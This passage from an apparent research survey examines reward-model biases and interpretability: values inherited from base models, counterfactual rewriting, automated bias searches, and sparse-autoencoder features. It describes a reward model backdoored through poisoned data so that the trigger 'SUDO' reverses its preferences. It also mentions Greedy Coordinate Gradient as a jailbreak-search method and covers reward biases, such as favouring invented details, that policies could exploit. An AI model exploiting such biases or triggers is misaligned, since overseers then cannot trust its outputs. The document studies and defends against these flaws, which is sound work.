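The Llama-based models favored agency words (about individual goals) only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (about relationships) than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

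The second list gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. A model that valued authority should rank authority words lower when asked for the worst thing. These differences may therefore reflect how well the words suit any short answer, and the results for agency, communion and care are better evidence about values.

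### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the language models they started from should differ in the same way. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

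They also searched the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between the two models. For this they used the weighted implicit reward introduced earlier, which they call the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

MWLR = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second model give to a token. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.30. The log-ratio is log(0.30/0.01) = 3.40, the average probability is 0.155, and the score is 0.155·3.40 = 0.53. Now take a meaningless token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸. Its log-ratio is 9.21, much larger than that of "Freedom", but its weighted score is only about 0.00000005.

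With the real probabilities, "Freedom" had the highest score of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, at 0.504. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.386, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the calculation for all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

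To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words related to authority, such as "respect", "tradition" and "obedience", then compared the copy with the original. When the test questions had the same format as the training data, those ten words had the ten highest MWLR scores. Three of the seven alternative measures also passed this test. One of them, which weights the log-ratio only by the second model's probability, still did as well as the MWLR when the format changed. Christian and colleagues preferred the MWLR because swapping the two models only reverses the signs of its scores.

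A drawback of the weighting is that a token's score depends on how often the models write it as well as on the implicit reward. The MWLR is therefore best understood as a list of the largest differences in what the models write. It also has the usual problem that a policy's first token may be only part of a word. "Un" and "Cur" came third and fourth in the comparison, probably because Llama was starting words such as "Understanding" and "Curiosity".

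### Reward models trained on identical data

The ten public models differ in their developers, data and training methods as well as their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

With about 77,000 human preference pairs from Skywork, the difference between the two models' agency and communion rankings was largest at the start, shrank over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped shrinking before it closed. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model had moved towards words such as "families" and "compromises".

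The researchers then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But a reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after training on the largest dataset.

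The two public reward models from a single developer still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. This suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't determine how much a reward model inherits, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the base model.

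This experiment is the strongest evidence for inheritance because it rules out differences in preference data as an explanation. But the two base models differ in size as well as family, and the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. It is unclear whether full training would erase more of the original model.

### From single words to full answers

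Reward models learn mostly from answers of several sentences or paragraphs, so their one-word scores could be a poor guide to how they score ordinary text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on full answers may give arbitrary rewards to unfinished ones. "Love" is a finished answer to a question that asks for one word, but preference data contain few one-word answers and so do little to determine their scores.

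The scores are not random, since the rankings change sensibly with the question and correlate with human choices. But the base model can influence an answer's score more when the preference data constrain that score less. Exhaustive token search therefore probably finds more inheritance from the base model than tests on full answers would.

Reward models can learn to score short answers sensibly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes one built on Qwen3-32B and trained to give consistent scores throughout an answer. Asked for the capital of Italy, it gave "Rome" the highest final score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the opening words and rose sharply at "Rome". Adding the false claim that Rome is known as the City of Love lowered the score. But this is a single factual question, and the model's special training makes it a poor guide to the ten ordinary reward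 models.

Christian and colleagues studied longer answers using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm originally designed to find text that makes language models ignore their safety training. It repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, using gradients to choose swaps likely to raise or lower the score. They ran it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. The highest-scoring single token had reached about 4.6, but short answers that combined "LIFE" or "LOVE" with formatting marks scored above 9. A longer, ungrammatical answer praising "authentic Love" reached 9.7, and strings of code fragments scored as low as about −17.

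Some earlier patterns also appeared in the search results. Answers that called the question subjective scored well for both the best and the worst thing, and "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both kinds of question. But the search may miss the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and its results are as unlike normal writing as single tokens are. The 2025 paper says that it did not formally test the framing effects or the agreement with people on longer answers. The agency and communion result was not tested on longer answers either, because a search on one Gemma-based model can't compare two model families.

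Later studies only partly fill the gap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models with high RewardBench scores, between 83.2 and 95.0, so that general weakness couldn't explain a failure. Two of them, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM, were also among the ten. The study found that better models weren't always less biased, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out the kind of bias that appeared in the one-word results.

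*One Bias After Another* reports that reward models also respond to the writing styles of particular language model families, so a policy may get an inflated reward for writing in the style of the reward model's own base model. The paper links this sensitivity partly to preference datasets in which a few families wrote many of the answers, so the finding doesn't show that the bias existed before preference training.

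In 2026, Christian and colleagues argued that these preferences should reach a trained policy, because the highest-scoring answers have the most influence on training, but they did not train a policy to check. They cite concurrent work in which RLHF narrowed but did not eliminate differences between language models with different bases. Those policies had inherited values from their own base models, so the result can't show how much the reward models contributed. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would train two copies of one policy, one with a Llama-based reward model and the other with a Gemma-based one, and compare what they write.

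The nearest evidence comes from *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which trained a reward model to score certain responses higher when an accompanying document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the score by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. After reinforcement learning, the effects in the policy were only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17 to 23 percent of the bias in the reward model. The paper attributes the reduction to the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, so a weaker penalty would probably transfer more of the bias to the policy.

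## Rewriting answers to see what moves the score

One-word answers are unusual inputs for a reward model. To test answers of ordinary length, researchers use counterfactuals, which change one property of an answer and keep the rest the same. Both versions respond to the same prompt, so the offset c(x) cancels when their scores are subtracted.

Comparing existing answers with and without the property is easier but can mislead. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset whose most negative answers also have more typos. A reward model that ignored sentiment and penalised typos would score the negative answers lower, so it would appear to penalise negative sentiment. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

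It is hard to change one attribute of an answer while keeping the rest the same. He et al. illustrate polished style by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The new sentence is more formal but also longer, with nine words instead of six. If its score goes up, the reward model may favour formality, length or both. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs designed to separate the quality of the content from its length. This works for length because researchers already suspected that length affected the score.

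### A fixed list of attributes

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from two answers that a reward model has ranked. A language model rewrites them along each of 15 preset attributes, such as clarity and correctness. The researchers call a rewrite a counterfactual if it reverses the ranking and a semifactual if it doesn't. Together, the two kinds show which attributes could have changed this particular ranking.

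Whether a rewrite reverses the ranking of two answers depends on how close their scores were, as well as on the attribute. If the answers score 5 and 2, a rewrite that lowers the better one's score by 2 points leaves the ranking unchanged. If they score 2.5 and 2, a drop of 0.6 reverses it. The average change in score is therefore a better measure of how sensitive the reward model is to an attribute than the number of reversals, which is a rough one.

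### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues estimate that average change and try to remove the errors that the rewriting model introduces. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when they asked it to change something else. To check whether such side effects matter, they rewrote answers to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote the results to reverse it back. The distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted, though it should have matched the original if the rewrites had changed only sentiment.

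Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. Suppose that positive sentiment is worth 1 point to a reward model and the absence of typos is worth 0.5:

| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 3.5 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 2.5 |

The first rewrite scores 1.5 more than the original, which overstates the effect of sentiment. It scores 1.0 more than the second rewrite, which is the correct effect because neither rewrite has typos. For an answer that starts out positive, a single rewrite would understate the effect at 0.5. In a dataset where 80 percent of the answers are negative, single rewrites would average 1.3, while double rewrites would still give 1.0.

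Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower the score more in positive answers. The method then measures the effect of sentiment in tidied-up text, which may differ from its effect in the original answers.

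The formality example violates the first assumption. A formal rewrite tends to be longer and an informal one shorter, so the lengths still differ after two rewrites. Double rewriting removes the rewriter's constant habits, such as correcting typos, but it can't separate two properties that change together. The rewriting instruction also partly defines the property. Changing "more helpful" to "more helpful, with additional relevant information" makes length part of what is being tested.

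### Using the reward model to find its own failures

Both methods require the researcher to name an attribute first. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses the reward model to guide a search for answers it scores wrongly. The search starts with a language model trained to write answers that people would prefer. At each step, it chooses from the language model's most probable next tokens, mainly by which one gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, the search uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. Scores for unfinished answers are unreliable, but they only steer the search, and the finished answer gets its own score.

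A rewritten answer counts as a failure if it is good but the reward model ranks it below the bad answer in the original pair, or if it is bad but ranks above the good one. Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on reward models they had trained on two safety datasets, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check that the good answers were still good and the bad ones still bad. Their search was better than random edits or attribute prompts at finding good answers with low scores. The simpler methods did about as well at finding bad answers with high scores.

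They then added corrected failures to the training data, which increased it by about 10 percent, and trained new reward models. On average, these were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words in answers, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other, which means they judged three and nine fewer pairs correctly out of 512.

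Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their method finds answers the reward model scores wrongly but doesn't explain why. Someone using it still has to work out what those answers have in common.

### Proposing biases in rounds

A language model can do that work too. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as a property A that the reward model likes and a trusted judge dislikes:

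R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

R(A) is the average difference in reward between versions of an answer with and without the property, and J(A) is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with the property. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, used in place of human judges.

The search begins with a language model that reads sampled answers and their scores and proposes properties more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat those already in the literature. *One Bias After Another*, for example, measured preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five reward models. A second model adds or removes each property in many answers, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the results. A language model then proposes variations on the most promising properties,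 and the cycle repeats. The final properties must still show the effect on new prompts with rewriting models from three companies, which makes it less likely that one model's habits caused it.

Wang and colleagues ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, which then held first place on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. Their strangest finding came from a single sampled answer with a typo in it:

| Round | Property | Average change in reward | Judge preferred it |
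|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search first found that the reward model penalised typos and repeated words, which aren't biases, and this led it to the model's preference for triple spaces. A person working from a list of suspected biases would be unlikely to find this preference. It appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

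Another preference seems more harmful. When prompts asked about plausible events that had never happened, the search found that including a short quotation from a named official raised the reward. The researchers then wrote a broader property by hand, which was that the answer gives specific, subtly false details about the event. This property raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred such answers only 16 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93 percent chance that people choose the answer with the invented details. The broader property also shows that a description can pass every test and still cover only a special case of what raises the reward.

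Some preferences exist only for certain kinds of prompt. Turning text into a list changed the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, so an average over all prompts would have hidden the effect.

Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, ten had statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. The ten may not all be faults. One is suggesting that people who believe a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. Claude judged that this made answers worse, but many people would consider it reasonable advice. The rewrites are good evidence that the suggestion raises the score, but calling it a bias depends on the judge's assessment.

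### Training an explainer on the test results

Wang and colleagues have to run a new search for each topic. RewardExplainer, a language model trained by He and colleagues, instead reads a prompt and two answers and writes short explanations of why a particular reward model prefers one of them. Each explanation names one behaviour that an editor can add or remove, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

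Each explanation m then faces the adding and removing tests described earlier. With y^L for the lower-scoring answer and y^H for the higher-scoring one, it passes both if

r(y^L with m) > r(y^L) and r(y^H without m) < r(y^H).

For the question "Why can cattle fly?", adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the same statement to the end of the stronger answer's explanation lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both tests count as passes, but the first is ambiguous because the new opening also made the weaker answer more accurate. That answer had been muddled about whether cattle have wings.

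Training has two stages, neither of which changes the reward model. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 more pairs, and the researchers run both tests on them. Explanations that pass become preferred outputs, and an equal number that fail become rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to favour the preferred outputs.

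He and colleagues evaluated three explainers, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. These are the results for FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3:

| Source of explanations | Passed the adding test | Passed the removing test | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' method | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
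| Explainers after imitation only | 45–47% | 40–42% | 32–33% |
| Explainers after training on test results | 59–65% | 55–59% | 44–48% |

Explainers trained only by imitation did slightly worse than GPT-4o, so the improvement came from training on the test results. The methods ranked in the same order for the other two reward models, where the fully trained explainers passed both tests 38 to 45 percent of the time. The 21 percent figure is a little unfair to Jiang and colleagues, because in this comparison GPT-4o picked three attributes from the list for each pair, whereas the original method tries the attributes out and reports what happened.

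More than half of even the best explainer's explanations failed, under a lenient standard that counted any change in the right direction. If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. A failed explanation may still be true, though. The percentages for the trained explainers on FsfairX are consistent with counts out of 900, three for every pair, so explanations that the rewriter couldn't apply probably counted as failures. An explanation may also fail because the behaviour it describes helps a good answer but does nothing for a bad one.

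An explanation can look right and still fail. When a language model saw only the two answers and one explanation from a trained explainer, it could tell which answer FsfairX had preferred 89 to 92 percent of the time. Most of these explanations therefore described a real difference between the answers, in the right direction, but the reward model often wasn't responding to that difference, or at least not reliably. GPT-4o's explanations sound just as plausible, but nearly two thirds of them failed, so a plausible explanation of a reward model's choice still needs to be tested.

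### Six suspected biases and a repair

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, another open reward model. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then merged these into six suspected biases. The paper illustrates each with a change to "You can expect around 70% accuracy", the reply to a question about a model's performance after an update:

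| Suspected bias | Example of the change |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
| Polished, prestigious style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" |
| Mirroring the user's context | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the scope | Mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive wording | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
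| Precise statements of uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Fifty pairs are enough to suggest biases but not to measure how common they are. Two of the six also conflict, since one rewards firmness and the other rewards caveats. Stating uncertainty can help the reader if it is accurate.

The biases depend more on human guesses than they seem to. He and colleagues don't give the explainer a fixed list, but their instructions for writing explanations mention unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and three of the six biases match these closely. Some of the training pairs also came from datasets about reward hacking. Wang and colleagues hide the purpose of their search from the model that proposes properties, which makes the search better suited to finding something nobody expected.

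He and colleagues also used suspected biases to retrain all three reward models. GPT-4o inserted a bias into the rejected answer of a preference pair, so that the reward model would learn to prefer the better answer anyway. They mixed these pairs with the same number of ordinary ones, and trained a comparison model on ordinary pairs only:

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
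|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted pairs helped in every case, but ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the gain on RewardHackBench. The evidence for targeting is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where it added about 5 points for FsfairX and 4 for RM-Mistral-7B beyond the gain from ordinary pairs. It added almost nothing for the Skywork model, which started out the least biased. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the models trained on targeted pairs scored between 1.3 points lower and 1.7 points higher than the originals.

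### Completeness, mechanism and effect on a policy

A careful rewrite gives evidence that a property changes the score, at least for the prompts and rewriters tested, but no information about properties that nobody tried. Wang and colleagues found candidate biases in only 7 of their 20 topics, and they doubt that their search was exhaustive.

They also tested the first step of their method with planted preferences for headings, lists and openings such as "Sure". The language model could often propose the right property even when random noise nearly hid its effect on the score. It did best when some of the sampled answers had the property and others didn't, and did poorly when nearly all or nearly none had it. So a bias towards something that language models rarely write would be easy to miss, unless a later variation happened to reach it, as one did with triple spaces. The test had ten trials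 per setting and did not cover the later rounds.

Rewriting also doesn't examine the network's internals. It can show that triple spaces raise the reward but not why, so the only way to find out whether tabs or double spaces do the same is to test them. Wang and colleagues suggest such oddities as targets for research on those internals. Their own first attempts to find undesirable features that raise the reward, using sparse autoencoders, worked less well than rewriting, but they still consider the approach viable.

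A bias in the reward model also does not necessarily reach a policy. Under the formula π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), with β = 0.1, an extra 0.41 of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 60. If the reference policy writes triple-spaced answers one time in a trillion, the trained policy will still almost never write them. Invented details are a more serious risk because language models already produce them, and their effect on the reward was six times as large. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy to check either case.

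Pathmanathan and Huang trained policies with both their original and repaired reward models. On one dataset, the policy trained with the repaired model gave answers that were equally readable and slightly less harmful. Because the repair covered many failures at once, the experiment doesn't show whether fixing any particular one caused the improvement.

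## Measurements inside reward models

Researchers can rewrite an answer and find that triple spaces raise its score, but this doesn't show how the network computes the increase. To learn how, they have to measure activations, usually along the direction of the reward head, w_r.

### The score as a sum of contributions

Each layer of a language model adds two vectors to a running total called the residual stream. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. In a model with 32 layers, the final activation at the last token is therefore the sum of 65 vectors: the token's starting vector, or embedding, and two from each layer. Multiplying each of them by w_r gives its share of the score:

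r = w_r·h_embed + Σ_ℓ (w_r·attn^(ℓ) + w_r·mlp^(ℓ)) + b.

A block can add a large vector to the stream and still contribute nothing, if that vector is at right angles to w_r.

The equation omits the rescaling that Llama models apply to the final activation before it reaches the head. The scale depends on the whole sum, but the contributions still add up exactly if all of them use the scale that the model applied to that text. Nadaf leaves the rescaling out when he projects the activations of earlier layers onto w_r, and reports that this makes little difference to his results on the depth at which preferences form.

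An attribution can sum exactly to the score without identifying what causes it. Suppose block A contributes 3 points to a score of 10, and block B contributes nothing unless A's output is missing, in which case it adds 3. Attribution assigns A 3 points, but removing A leaves the score at 10. Now suppose A and B both depend on an earlier block, C, which adds nothing along w_r itself. Attribution assigns C 0 points, but removing it lowers the score by 3.

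### Where preferences form in two reward models

Nadaf applied his library, reward-lens, to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers. For each pair of answers, he computed provisional scores after every layer and recorded the depth, as a fraction of the network, at which the gap between the scores first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, the average depth ranged from 0.90 to 0.93 depending on the category of prompt, or around layer 29. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, and individual pairs varied much more.

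Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's pattern to its 19 objectives, but he measured the pattern along the average of their directions, which isn't the axis that produces the score. The Skywork result doesn't have this problem, but it is easy to overinterpret because earlier layers may already encode, in directions other than w_r, which answer is better. The last layers may only convert that information into a score.

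Attribution also pointed to the end of the network, with the last layer's MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category tested, in both models. Nadaf then used activation patching to check whether the blocks with large contributions also had large causal effects on the score. He replaced the output of each of the 64 blocks in turn with its output on the rejected answer, and ranked the blocks by how much the score changed. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. It would be close to 1 if attribution predicted causal effects.

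For one pair of answers, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points to the score gap, more than any other block, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other blocks can compensate for a late MLP, but nothing can replace the information that the early layers supply.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in methods. Attribution covers only the last token, whereas Nadaf's patching copies a block's output at every position from the start up to the length of the shorter text. In the first layer, this mixes information about one answer's words into the processing of the other, so a huge effect is unsurprising and is weak evidence about preferences. In the last layer, only the final token can still affect the score. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token lies beyond the copied positions,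 so patching the last layer can't change the score, however much that layer contributes.

The test was also very small, with one pair of answers for each of three categories in each model. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. Patching every block takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 200 pairs would take more than four days on Nadaf's single graphics card. Nadaf acknowledges that the results for individual categories describe single examples. The experiment is a useful warning against treating attribution as causal evidence, but weak evidence about where these models compute their preferences.

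The library's tests for specific biases are weaker still, because each uses one to three pairs of answers. They suggest that the Skywork model penalises confident wording and longer answers, but another measurement in the same paper conflicts with this. Nadaf used pairs of contrasting texts to compute a direction in activation space for each of six concepts, including verbosity, confidence and hedging, and compared these directions with w_r. For the Skywork model, all six had cosines of about 0.25 to 0.34 with w_r. Because hedging is the opposite of confidence, the directions probably share some property other than the ones they are named after.

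Nadaf also added each direction to the residual stream and found that the score rose linearly with the amount added. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as it would be if the added vector reached the reward head almost unchanged. Although an intervention could have been stronger evidence, this one adds little to the cosines and can't show whether the directions are named correctly. That weakens the case for his untested suggestion of editing the "agreement" direction out of the reward head.

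### Looking for features

A block in a network can do many things at once, so a large contribution from the last MLP doesn't reveal what the model rewards. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer smaller units. Nadaf proposes using w_r·d_i to test whether a few features account for most of the reward, but he has not run the experiment.

Published studies have mostly used layers well before the last, where a feature's effect on the score depends on everything the later layers do with it. Besides the studies introduced earlier, Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, trained SAEs on a process reward model for maths. The four studies differ in how they chose features and in whether they tested them:

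| Study | Reward model | Layers | How researchers chose and named features | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* | One model, 7 billion parameters | Six, from 2 to 20 | Largest effect on the score; named by hand | Removing features and writing new answers |
| *SAFER* | Two Llama-based models, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Three quarters of the way through | Difference between chosen and rejected answers; GPT-4o interpreted and rated them | Indirect: changing the training data and retraining |
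| Song and colleagues | A process reward model for maths | All | Statistical tests on steps labelled by hand | Adjusting the features, with random ones for comparison |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 12 | Largest increase after altering the text; not named | Suppressing 200 features |

### Superficial rules in a preference model

Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann did the first of these studies in 2024. They started with the 2,000 comparisons, out of about 160,000, in which the reward model's two scores differed most. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, too many to remove one at a time, so they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect and kept the top 300. They then removed those individually and measured the actual change in the score.

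Riggs named each feature by reading the texts whose scores changed most when it was removed. One feature was active when an answer included "I don't know", and removing the feature raised the score of one such answer from 4.79 to 6.02. He then used the names to predict how the model would score answers he wrote himself. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. An answer with a made-up web address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

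These predictions are better evidence than a list of feature names, because they could have failed, and some did. Riggs couldn't change the score using features that seemed to represent film titles and famous people. Even when a prediction succeeded, removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the gap between two answers' scores. The rest of the gap may come from features he didn't find or computations the SAE doesn't capture. The SAEs also got worse in later layers, which is a problem if preferences form there.

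The penalty for web addresses probably comes from the training data. A reader of the post found that, in pairs where only one answer contained "https://", people rejected that answer 940 times and preferred it 199 times. A model that always penalises web addresses would be right about 83 percent of the time on these pairs, but it would also penalise useful addresses.

Another reader asked whether Riggs could have found the same rules more simply, by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. Riggs replied that SAE features can also reveal when an edit changes something by accident, such as the punctuation at the end of a deleted sentence. The post doesn't compare the two approaches. Wang and colleagues later found that rewriting answers worked better than their first attempts with SAEs, which gives the objection some support.

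### Safety features as a way to sort training data

*SAFER* started from the idea that features relevant to safety should differ between the chosen and rejected answers in safety data. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features and calculated a contrast for each one:

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)/(h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the feature's total activation on chosen and rejected answers. The constant C prevents rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80 percent of the time.

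To test these features, the researchers used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. They reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. This table gives the accuracy of the new models on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench after they reversed 5 percent of the labels:

| How the researchers picked pairs | Safety (1B model) | Chat (1B model) | Safety (3B model) | Chat (3B model) |
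|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in score | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified pairs that affected safety and little else. Reversing the labels on 0.5 percent of pairs, or about 500, reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1. Discarding the pairs that scored lowest on the features instead improved safety accuracy by less than 2 points.

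This shows that the features are useful for sorting data. Testing directly whether the reward model relies on them would require switching off a feature in the trained model and checking whether the score changes. The experiments also lack a comparison with an ordinary text classifier, which might have picked out the same pairs without using the network's internals.

The feature names are uncertain too. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But its contrast was positive (0.59), so it was more active in the chosen answers, which should be the safer ones. Perhaps it responds to any mention of harm, including in refusals.

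### When features track something other than quality

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found that a comparison with a text classifier can completely change the interpretation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 22 activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning that had earned a high reward and 1,000 that had earned a low one. Llama 3.1 8B is a language model, so the study concerns features sorted by reward, not the workings of a reward model.

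A small set of features separated the two groups almost perfectly. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.79 for the selected features and 0.005 for the full set of 16,384. Nagilla and colleagues named two features based on the tokens that activated them most, but did not test whether either one affected the model's reasoning. It is therefore unclear whether the selected features represent good reasoning, even though one responded to mathematical symbols.

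They did test whether the groups differed in simpler ways. A classifier that only counted words and phrases rated the high-reward text above the low-reward text in 75 percent of comparisons between unseen examples. Another classifier did so 70 percent of the time using only the text's length, whether it closed its reasoning section and whether it put an answer in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the others. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

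Completeness may not be the whole explanation. The 70 percent figure varied widely between test runs. The word-counting classifier also did almost as well after the researchers removed words related to the answer's format, so other differences in vocabulary must also separate the groups. Even so, features chosen because they differ between good and bad answers may represent anything that differs between them. *SAFER* chose its features this way, although it used GPT-4o's ratings to filter out those with no obvious connection to safety.

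The same problem could affect *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, in which researchers altered answers without changing their meaning until a reward model reversed its preference. A classifier that used SAE features from a Skywork model could tell paraphrased pairs from the originals with 94.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50.9 percent for one that used the raw activations. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the features may partly reflect its style. In another test, the researchers added warnings to good answers and endorsements to bad ones. The SAE-based classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9 to 83.1 percent when they switched to new phrases, so it had learned something general but also relied partly on the original wording.

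### Evidence from suppressing features

The same study provides some of the best causal evidence about features in reward models. One of its four models had a backdoor because other researchers had trained it on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed 92.5 percent of the preferences it had previously got right on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The researchers then suppressed the 200 features whose activation increased most when the trigger was present. This restored 95.1 percent of the reversed preferences in the test set, while 95.6 percent of ordinary pairs remained correct.

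The backdoor therefore depends on activity that these features capture in layer 12. This is consistent with Nadaf's finding that preferences form much later, because later layers can use the information from layer 12 to produce the score. But the researchers found these features using a trigger they already knew. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have a much harder task.

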